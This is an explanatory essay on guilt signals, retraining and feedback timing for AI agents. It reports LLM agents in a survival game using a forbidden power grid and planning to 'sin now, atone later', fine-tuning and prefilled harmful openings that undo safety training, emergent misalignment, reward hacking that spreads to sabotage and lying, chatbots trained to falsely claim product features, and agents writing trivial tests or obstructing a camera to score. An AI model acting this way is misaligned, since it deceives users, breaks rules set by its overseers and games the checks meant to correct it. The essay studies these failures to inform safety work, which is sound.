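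Simulated guilt can sharply reduce how often an agent breaks a rule within one task, especially if the software also keeps a written record of each violation. Its advantage over a warning given beforehand is much less certain. Simulated guilt does not change the agent's weights.

### The ethical governor and the ethical adaptor

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a robot with one component that acts before the robot uses force and another that acts afterwards. The first, called the ethical governor, checks each planned attack against a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking near a cultural landmark. If none applies and the robot's orders require an attack, the governor looks for the weapon and firing pattern that will do the least unintended damage. In one simulation, an aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where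 it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a landmark.

The second component, the ethical adaptor, compares the damage after an attack with the damage the robot had predicted. If the actual damage is clearly greater, the adaptor adds this amount to the guilt variable:

guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of several kinds of harm, plus any contribution from a human operator. The threshold θ is set for each robot before the mission, and a ranges from 0 to 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important.

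In the main simulation, an aircraft dropped a guided bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building.

| Harm | Amount | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Deaths beyond what the mission allowed | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the mission allowed | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows measure how badly the robot had underestimated the harm. With a set to 0.75, guilt rose by 0.75 × 77, or 57.75. This passed the threshold for guided bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. The aircraft attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. Guilt reached its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon until an operator overrode it or staff reviewed the mission.

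Nearly all of this guilt came from the robot's prediction errors. If the robot had foreseen both deaths and the mission had allowed them, the attack would have added at most 1.5 points, and the robot could have made 66 such attacks without reaching the maximum. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders, and different weights would change this result. A designer who copies the formula should still decide whether guilt is meant to measure harm or prediction error.

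The adaptor restricts the robot's actions but doesn't improve its judgement. The software that underestimated the damage from the first attack will make the same mistake on the next mission. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin says the aim is to make events that cause guilt less likely to recur, and during a mission the adaptor works towards this by taking weapons away. The design also included a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions, but Arkin and colleagues had not built it. Without that review, the robot would fail a removal test as soon as an operator reset the guilt variable.

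One advantage of taking options away over sending a guilt message is that it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. For the disk-space agent, software could remove the delete command after the first unexpected loss.

### When guilt pays in evolutionary models

Guilt puts the agent that has it at a disadvantage, so evolutionary game theorists have studied when it can survive among agents without it. In their models, strategies that earn more points spread through a population. Most use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) give each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The same two players meet repeatedly and sometimes defect by accident.

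A guilt-prone player in this model apologises after an accidental defection, gives up some of its payoff to do so, and forgives others who apologise. A faker also apologises but keeps defecting.

If each round has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, and there are no later accidents, a guilt-prone player who apologises can expect 19 more rounds of cooperation, each worth one point more than mutual defection. A faker gains only about 2 points, from exploiting the partner once more, and must then apologise again. If a player loses 5 points by apologising, an apology is worthwhile for the guilt-prone player but not for the faker. If the chance of another round is only 50 per cent, each gains one point on average, so no deduction can make apologising worthwhile for the guilt-prone player alone. Rosenstock and O'Connor find that guilty apology is most likely to evolve when interactions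 are long, the deduction for apologising is not too large and guilt is hard to fake.

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models guilt as a counter that rises by one with each defection. When the counter reaches a threshold, the agent gives up γ of its payoff to lower it. Some agents then switch to cooperation, while others keep defecting. Agents with "social" guilt give up γ only if their partner is also prone to guilt, and finding this out reduces their payoff by a separate amount, γₛ.

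When every agent can meet every other, guilt that ignores the partner dies out, because guiltless defectors exploit it. Social guilt has the advantage over guiltless defection if

γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where Ω is the number of rounds, c is what cooperating costs an agent and b is what it gives the partner. With ten rounds, b at 2, c at 1 and no cost for checking the partner, γ must be below 9. It must also be above 1, the cost of cooperating. Otherwise, agents that pay for their guilt and carry on defecting have the advantage over those that reform. When agents meet only their neighbours, guilt survives over a wider range of costs, and even the kind that ignores the partner can persist in clusters.

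Guilt that carries too small a penalty therefore does little to deter wrongdoing. This is a problem for language models, because they lose nothing by apologising. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Rosenstock says of a present-day chatbot that "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry." Arkin and Ulam's adaptor is closer to the simulations than a guilt message is, because it imposes a real penalty by taking weapons away.

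### A survival game with a forbidden power source

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests guilt messages in a game called DECIDE-SIM. Four agents running the same language model try to keep their power above zero for 13 turns, and each loses one unit per turn. They can draw power from a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The instructions forbid using the grid because it supplies hospitals and homes. Agents can also talk, and give each other power if they meet at a discussion table. Moving to another location takes a turn.

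When power is scarce, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5. The battery holds 10, so all four can survive if each draws 2.5. In the medium and plentiful conditions, the agents start with 15 or 30 units and don't need any more.

The researchers first ran 11 models without simulated guilt, ten times in each condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used the grid, although only 45 per cent of its agents survived when power was scarce. Agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid 36 times per game under scarcity and almost 25 times when they had plenty, because they were hoarding power as well as meeting their needs.

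Mohammadi and Yavari then gave a guilt variable to two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-2.5-72B. Each turn, an agent's guilt C changes as follows:

C ← max(0, C − 1) + 10 × (1 if the agent used the grid, otherwise 0)

The software caps C at 10. C stays high for about three turns, during which the agent reads that it feels strong guilt and has "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second variable produces a message of satisfaction after an agent gives or receives power or spends time at the discussion table.

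In another condition, the software also stored a note of each violation, with the turn and the guilt that followed. The researchers compared these conditions with a prompt that described the guilt and satisfaction in advance. The table shows violations per game for all four agents combined.

| Power supply and model | No guilt | Guilt described beforehand | Guilt message afterwards | Message and stored note |
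|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, Gemini | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarce, Qwen | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Medium, Gemini | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium, Qwen | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Plentiful, Gemini | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Plentiful, Qwen | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Every arrangement reduced violations, and adding the stored note to the message reduced them further in all six rows. But the message clearly outperformed the prompt in only one row, Qwen under scarcity. When power was plentiful, the prompt led to fewer violations than the message for both models, although Qwen's results varied so much between games that its difference could be due to chance. For Gemini, the prompt also averaged fewer violations than the message and note together.

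One likely reason is that a message shown only after a violation can't prevent the first one. When agents have all the power they need, a mild warning may be enough to keep them from using the grid. Under scarcity, Qwen agents had a stronger reason to use it, and the same warning stopped far fewer violations.

The researchers also tested the two messages separately. Under scarcity, guilt accounted for most of the reduction. Guilt alone brought violations down to 8.8 for Gemini and 8.9 for Qwen, while satisfaction alone left them at 33.1 and 20.3. With plentiful power, however, satisfaction alone cut Qwen's violations from 19.7 to 4.3. This drop might have little to do with morality, because agents earned satisfaction by sitting at the discussion table, where they couldn't reach the grid.

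The best result under scarcity came with a retrospective signal. Qwen agents with the message and the note averaged 3.9 violations per game, and the reported spread fits only nine games with four violations and one with three. Since each game had four agents, it looks like each agent used the grid once and then stopped. But a single use supplied 10 units to an agent that had been short by only 2.5. The experiment therefore shows that guilt can stop hoarding, but it doesn't show that guilt would still restrain an agent that needed the grid again.

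### Planned atonement

Agents that knew about the guilt in advance sometimes included it in their plans. In one game, a Gemini agent found the battery empty and decided to use the grid "despite the guilt it will cause". It planned to relieve that guilt afterwards by going to the discussion table and giving another agent some power. Qwen agents wrote similar plans to take power now and help others later. Mohammadi and Yavari call this transactional morality, or "sin now, atone later".

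Such a plan makes sense if guilt is a penalty to weigh against the gain and atonement reduces that penalty. Suppose an agent values the extra power at 10, the guilt subtracts 12, and helping someone afterwards restores 5. The agent would leave the grid alone if it couldn't atone, but atonement reduces the penalty to 7, which makes the violation worthwhile. The agents in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model that accept the penalty for guilt and keep defecting are doing much the same.

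The planned atonement would not have helped the victims. The grid supplied hospitals and homes, but the agents planned to give power to one another. Agents that received the guilt message after the act also tried to make amends to the other agents instead of the victims. They apologised to them, invited them to talk and tried to share their power.

### Whether the timing made the difference

Mohammadi and Yavari's memory condition is the best evidence against their own explanation, which is that they think guilt works better after the act because the agent can't plan for it. After one violation, an agent has read the guilt message and can expect it next time, and a stored note that using the grid led to guilt makes it even easier to expect. If guilt worked by being unexpected, the notes should have encouraged planned atonement and made the results worse, but violations fell. This fits Baumeister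 and colleagues' feedback theory.

The logs of planned atonement are also examples, with no count of how often it happened. Gemini agents wrote some of the clearest such plans, yet under scarcity Gemini broke the rule almost as rarely with the prompt (8.5 times) as with the message afterwards (8.2). Planned atonement therefore can't have made the prompt much worse than the message for Gemini.

The two conditions differed in wording and placement as well as timing. The prompt stated a general rule among the game's instructions, whereas the later message described the agent's current state in the first person, next to the latest news of the game. A recent, specific sentence may simply have more influence than an earlier, general one. Researchers could check this by showing the same first-person message to agents that have reached the grid but not yet used it.

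Guilt may also reduce violations by using up turns. An agent with an "impulse to rectify" may spend turns walking to the table and inviting the others, when it could otherwise have stayed at the grid and taken power every turn. A message that sent agents to the table for a harmless reason would show how much of the effect comes from the lost turns.

Outside a game, detecting the violation is the hardest part. In DECIDE-SIM, the software immediately detected when an agent had used the grid, and the instructions had already described this as a major ethical violation. Mohammadi and Yavari acknowledge that agents would ideally identify unethical acts for themselves. The disk-space agent would receive no guilt message until someone reported the loss.

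### Apologies from newer models

The two models given guilt were already old by late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that mainstream models still take risky actions under survival pressure. In its case study, an agent managed a company's financial data and faced dismissal if the company kept losing money.

The closest test on recent models concerns apologies. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model how each had just played in a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and then chose whether to cooperate. The table covers cases in which the first copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

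| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

When Claude did not apologise for such a defection, it cooperated only 41 per cent of the time, so its apologies helped predict whether it would cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time, leaving too few cases without an apology to compare. Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised after both copies defected, doing so 49 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent if it had not apologised.

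The reason a model gave for its decision was no better as a guide. Ufeoshi and colleagues found that when the models knew about one earlier round and the defector chose "repair trust" as its reason, both copies of Claude then cooperated about 74 per cent of the time, compared with only 23 per cent for Mistral.

Whether Claude apologised also depended on what it knew about the earlier round. After defecting against a cooperator, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both copies had apologised in the previous round, but only 23 per cent of the time if it alone had apologised.

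In a second experiment, a copy could add compensation to its apology by taking on some of the other copy's penalty points. After a one-sided defection, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude or Mistral. Taking on penalty points therefore doesn't guarantee that an apology will work, although the evolutionary models suggest that such a sacrifice should help.

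The models chose when to apologise, so the study can't show that apologising made them cooperate. The researchers also told the models about the defection rather than letting them decide whether to defect. Each game ended after one more choice, too soon to reveal a lasting change.

### Written lessons from failure

The stored note in DECIDE-SIM turns a failure into text for the next attempt, as several other methods do. Reflexion (2023), an early example for language model agents, adds the model's own account of a failed attempt to the context for the next one. Claude Code's notes and the feedback from Chen and colleagues' checker use the same idea.

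These methods differ in who writes the lesson. In DECIDE-SIM, the software wrote it from a fixed template and a violation it had recorded, so the lesson was always accurate. With Reflexion, the model has to work out why it failed. That is much harder, which may be why Tie and colleagues found that Reflexion lowered accuracy on some questions unless the model could also use outside tools.

Erasing the note should remove its influence, because the weights stay the same. Mohammadi and Yavari did not test this by deleting notes during a game or carrying them into a new one. Their closest test compared the guilt message with and without a note. Without a note, the message lapsed after about three turns, and Gemini agents under scarcity committed about two violations each. With a note, they committed about 1.4. This is consistent with the agents' restraint depending on having the text in context,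 but the researchers do not report whether the extra violations came after the message lapsed.

A lesson the agent records will last whether or not it is right. The blackjack players in Marcatto and colleagues' study abandoned a sensible strategy after one unlucky loss, and an agent could easily make the same mistake when it writes a note. Suppose a user complains that the disk-space agent asked an unnecessary question, and the agent records that files in this folder are always safe to delete. It will then read this advice before every clean-up, even when the folder holds unsaved work.

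Some invented numbers show how accurate the notes need to be. The agent deletes unsaved files in 20 per cent of runs without a note. Say this falls to 2 per cent with a correct note and rises to 60 per cent with a wrong one. If a share w of the notes is wrong, the average rate is

0.02(1 − w) + 0.60w

This is above 20 per cent when w exceeds about 0.31, so the memory does more harm than good if roughly a third of its lessons are wrong. A developer can lower that risk by having the software store each lesson with a record of what happened, such as which files the agent deleted and who needed them. A person or the agent can then check the lesson against the record before relying on it.

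## Retraining on harmful outputs

To retrain a model, a developer collects its outputs, has people or another model judge them, and adjusts the weights to make harmful outputs less likely. The judgement comes after the act, as a correction or a confession does.

An improvement made by retraining remains after the harm signal is gone, though later training can undo it. The retraining may change only the first words of an answer, or it may affect behaviour that nobody judged. A judge who doesn't yet know an output's consequences can reward a harmful output.

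### From a judgement to new weights

The basic method is called policy gradient. Let x be the prompt, y a whole answer, r(y) the reward that the judge gives it and θ the weights. The developer wants to raise the average reward,

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer. The gradient, written ∇, shows how a small change in each weight would affect a quantity. Because the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ ln π = ∇π/π, we can replace ∇π with π ∇ ln π, which gives

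∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇ ln π(y | x)

This is an average over answers that the model itself writes, so the developer can estimate it from a sample. After each answer, the training software makes the update

θ ← θ + η r(y) ∇ ln π(y | x)

where η is the step size. A positive reward makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same reward applies to every token. If an agent lists a folder's contents and then deletes the folder, the penalty also applies to the harmless listing. Training attributes the harm to the deletion only after many runs, including some in which the agent lists the folder and then asks. A value function trained by temporal-difference learning can attribute the harm more precisely.

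We can treat each of the disk-space agent's actions as a single choice with its own score, where the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the agent deletes unsaved files and the judge gives a reward of −1, an update with a step size of 1 lowers the score for deletion by 1 minus deletion's probability. It raises every other action's score by that action's own probability.

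| Action | Old probability | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unsaved files | 20% | −0.8 | 6.8% |
| Ask the user | 50% | +0.5 | 62.5% |
| Archive files | 30% | +0.3 | 30.7% |

The new probability of deletion is 0.20 × exp(−0.8), or 0.090, divided by the total for all three actions, 1.319, which gives 6.8 per cent. The policy's expected harm falls from 0.21 to 0.092. The deletion rate stays at 6.8 per cent in a new conversation without the judge. The decoder with λ = 3 achieved a lower rate of 1.8 per cent while it was running, but the rate went back to 20 per cent without it. Real training uses far smaller steps and many more outputs than this example.

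The judge gave no feedback on asking or archiving, yet asking increased much more because the agent already asked more often than it archived. After a second penalised deletion, the agent deletes 1.7 per cent of the time, asks 72.4 per cent and archives 25.9 per cent. Penalties alone can therefore push an agent towards always asking, even if the judge would have rated archiving just as highly.

As deletions become rarer, the agent also has fewer penalties to learn from. At a deletion rate of 20 per cent, the judge can penalise one run in five, but at 1.7 per cent it can penalise only one in 60. Harmless runs earn a reward of zero, so they don't change the agent's behaviour. Developers usually fix this by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. In the original example the average is −0.2, so asking counts as +0.2, and a single run in which the agent asks lowers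 the chance of deletion from 20 to 18.7 per cent.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a model on such comparisons. It assumes that the probability that a judge prefers answer w to answer l is

σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

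The judge is therefore equally likely to choose either answer if their rewards are equal, and more likely to choose w as w's advantage grows.

DPO then uses the same result as value-guided decoding. If π₀ is the original model, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to π₀ is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where β does the job of 1/λ. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z. The term with Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice:

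L = −ln σ(β ln[π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)] − β ln[π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)])

In effect, DPO tries to build into the weights the reweighted policy that a decoder would have to compute every time.

Suppose the judge prefers asking over deleting. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β and the step size both at 1, one update raises the score for asking by 0.5, lowers the score for deleting by 0.5 and leaves the score for archiving unchanged. The agent then deletes 9.7 per cent of the time, asks 66.2 per cent and archives 24.1 per cent. If the judge had preferred archiving over deleting, deletion would have fallen about as far, to 10.9 per cent, but the agent would have archived 44.3 per cent of the time. The answer paired with the harmful one therefore largely determines what replaces it.

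A second update on the same comparison changes the two scores by only 0.27, because the model already leans the judge's way.

These calculations give each action a separate score. In a real model, billions of shared weights produce every answer, so an update can change how the model replies to prompts the judge never received. It can also make a harmful answer less likely without changing most of that answer.

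### Safety training a few tokens deep

The easiest way to keep a model from giving a harmful answer is to make it start with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that the models of the time relied heavily on this shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model had no safety training, but starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent.

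They also compared the safety-trained and base models token by token along harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so the training had barely changed how the model would continue a harmful answer it had already begun.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. Suppose the disk-space agent starts a delete command 20 per cent of the time and always finishes it. Retraining could lower that rate to 6.8 per cent by making the command's first token rarer. The agent would still finish every command it started, so it would delete the files every time a user's template supplied that token.

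Ordinary training does little to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun one. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the judge has little chance to penalise what would follow.

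Qi and colleagues supplied those harmful openings themselves. They also trained a second version of the model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text included up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. The table shows how often each version went on to give a harmful answer.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | With recovery training |
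|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The recovery training also halved the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on the same 330 requests. On ordinary tasks, the model's win rate against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

Others have since trained models to recover from bad beginnings, using methods such as Zhang and colleagues' reset tokens and RECAP. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppressed the unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. The models also became harder to attack by supplying the opening of an answer. So standard preference training still left much room for improvement in 2026,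 at least in these models.

A model may keep recognising harm long after it has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm becomes easier to detect as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when software interrupts the answer with the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and much fainter in the text the model is writing. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude models went ahead with acts that their activations marked as unsafe. The link from recognising harm to stopping, rather than the recognition itself, seems to be shallow, and recovery training strengthens that link.

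### How later training undoes it

A change in the weights passes the removal test, but that test only removes a signal and doesn't add a new one. Fine-tuning, in which a customer or researcher further trains a finished model on their own data, can quickly reverse safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The updates most changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, where the safety training had been concentrated.

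Fine-tuning on harmless data can also raise the rate by accident. Dialogue summaries raised it to 23.4 per cent and database queries to 15.4 per cent, while school maths had little effect (3.3 per cent). Gemma-1.1-7B never went above 2.9 per cent on any of these datasets, so the danger depends a lot on the model.

Qi and colleagues found that they could prevent much of the damage by protecting the first five tokens. Their method multiplies the normal fine-tuning update at token position t by

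2σ(βₜ[ln π₀ − ln π])

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of the training token before and during fine-tuning. At the start the two are equal and the factor is 1. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was, the factor falls to 0.02 at positions 2 to 5, where βₜ is 2, but only to 0.89 at later positions, where βₜ is 0.1. The model can still learn the new task, but it can't easily unlearn how it begins an answer.

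With this protection, training on the 100 harmful examples produced a rate of 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9. After training on summaries the rate was 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were nearly as good as without it. Maths accuracy dropped more, from 41.7 per cent to 37.4. As with a decoder, a company can impose this protection on customers who train through its interface, but people who have the weights can leave it out.

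Llama-2 and the first Gemma models are old, so these percentages are not estimates for current systems. Still, I see no reason to think the basic weakness has gone away, because if a developer can lower the probability of deletion by changing the weights, someone else can raise it again the same way.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining also fails when the judge rewards the wrong output. If the judge in the disk-space example sees only that the agent has freed space and gives it +1 for deleting the files, the same update raises the chance of deletion from 20 to 45.9 per cent. One penalised deletion after that lowers it to 27.2 per cent, which is still above the original 20.

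Because of emergent misalignment, retraining a model on examples of deletion may also make it behave badly in other ways. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in general. One hypothesis is that the examples strengthen a broad "evil persona", which the model can then express on any subject. This isn't so strange, because "write bad code" and "be the kind of assistant that does bad things" both fit the examples, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

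Cheating can spread in the same way. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined bad actors. As the headline indicates, strict instructions not to cheat made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating despite a ban teaches it to break rules, while without a ban it learns only the trick. That would also justify Anthropic's worry about the training task in which Claude's guilt feature was active while it earned its reward. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic again reported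 in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Even if a grader judges every output correctly, its judgments don't fully determine what the model learns. A model penalised for deleting unsaved files could learn not to destroy people's work, or it could learn to avoid whatever the grader marks down. OpenAI calls this second behaviour reward-seeking, and found that training versions of several frontier models explicitly reasoned about what their grader would reward. A reward-seeking model could look flawless in training and still delete files where it expected no penalty. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to conceal it.

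### Realigning a misaligned model

The obvious remedy for training that has gone wrong is to retrain the model on good outputs. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested how well this works on three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then retrained each copy on either the same questions with correct answers or the same tasks with secure code, matching its original training.

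The researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes, dangerous advice and the like. They generated ten responses to each prompt, kept the most harmful and had GPT-4.1 grade it. They also asked the models to choose between harmful and harmless intentions, and to rate their own harmfulness. All scores run from 0 to 1. The original models averaged 0.07 for harmful responses and 0 for harmful intentions.

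| Training data and measure | After bad training | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmful responses | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: harmful responses | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: harmful intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

On average, realignment reversed less than half of the rise in harmful responses, although it used as many good examples as there had been bad ones. The effect varied widely between models. The full-size GPT-4.1 trained on trivia fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the two smaller versions fell only from about 0.67 to about 0.55. The smallest model trained on code got slightly worse, from 0.21 to 0.23.

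The researchers kept the worst of ten responses, so a score of 0.43 means that the model could still easily produce bad replies, though its typical reply may have been better. The experiment tried only one remedy, in the same narrow domain as the original fault. Examples of good conduct across many subjects might work better.

Vaugrante and colleagues emphasise the correlation of 0.79 between the models' self-ratings and their behaviour across 15 versions. I find the gap between the two after realignment more important. The trivia models had almost stopped choosing harmful intentions, but were still far more harmful than before the bad training. A developer who checked the repair by asking the model about itself would conclude that the repair had worked. As in the research on anticipated regret, intentions and behaviour can differ, so a test of retraining has to measure behaviour.

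### Judging after the consequences

A user who has just received advice can only guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. If developers train a model on ratings given right away, the model can earn a higher reward by raising the user's hopes than by helping. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to show the judge the consequences before asking for a rating.

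The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each shopping conversation, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, while the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. It chose one product or none, then compared two conversations and picked the one with the better service. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the simulated user made this comparison straight after its decision. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first learned how the decision had turned out, for example whether the television it bought had the resolution it needed. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

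The researchers used a utility score to measure how good the user's decision really was. The score was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought didn't meet their requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid €1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost €800 scored 0.8.

With ordinary feedback, the simulated user became more satisfied during training, while true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the user needed a screen with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on ordinary feedback falsely said two of the products had it, whereas the chatbot trained with hindsight said none did.

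Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots to make a purchase in a simulated shop. They rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement, and buyers could return it.

| Measure | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
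| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people liked the two chatbots equally well before they knew the outcome, which makes the problem easy to miss. Unlike Gilbert and colleagues' subway riders, these shoppers had little idea how much regret they would feel, because the chatbot had hidden the reason for it.

Liang and colleagues explain the advantage mathematically. Ordinary feedback depends on the outcome the user expects, which the chatbot can influence by what it says. Hindsight feedback instead uses an outcome drawn from a separate world model that doesn't take the conversation as input. The chatbot therefore can't skew that outcome in its own favour, though the world model may still be wrong.

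The experiment doesn't separate the timing of the judgement from what the judge knew. A judge with the product table would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution at once. The results therefore support using a better-informed judge, and waiting for the outcome is one way to get one. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television meets a stated requirement than whether somebody will need an old folder next spring. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

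The training also improved behaviour outside shopping. A version of Llama-3-8B trained only on the shopping task scored 0.50 on tests of hallucination, up from 0.44, and refused 71 per cent of requests in a privacy test, up from 62 per cent. With ordinary feedback, the figures were 0.43 and 58 per cent. Narrow training can evidently have good broad effects as well as bad ones, as Anthropic also found in *Teaching Claude Why*.

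### The case for judging by foresight

Farquhar and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want the judge to approve each of an agent's steps by how useful it looks in advance, never by what followed. They worry that an agent working in several steps could use an early step to corrupt the evidence about a later one.

Suppose an agent writes a check for whether a clean-up is safe, then does the clean-up and gets a score from its own check.

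| First step | Judge's approval now | Score for the clean-up later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a thorough check | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Write an easy check | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from the current step onwards, so it favours the easy check. Under myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the reward for a step is

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the judge's estimate of how much the step will help later. The clean-up's score has no effect on the training of the first step, so the thorough check wins by 0.9 to 0.6. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the judge.

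Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which let poor code score highly. With MONA, its scores were lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the "right" decision. With ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and its decisions varied accordingly. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality. In the third, a simple simulated agent earned a point for pushing a block into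 a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after that. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera and score twice, which it didn't learn to do with MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the loan task so that a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and they based approval of the summary on the result. The cheating came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about hindsight feedback, and name Liang and colleagues' method in particular.

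I don't think the loan result refutes RLHS. In the shopping task, the outcome measured what the developers wanted, because a user who needs 8K resolution is worse off without it. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded what the rules prohibited. Hindsight gives the judge better knowledge of the outcome, which helps if the outcome is a good measure and hurts if the agent can exploit a flaw in it. The loan experiment shows that an agent will find such a flaw even when a frozen model stands between it and the reward.

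The methods also address different faults. The false claim about 8K resolution takes a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent that kind of cheating. They would leave it to methods that help people judge individual outputs. MONA also won't correct a reviewer's mistakes, such as wrongly approving a deletion, because the outcome never enters the reward.

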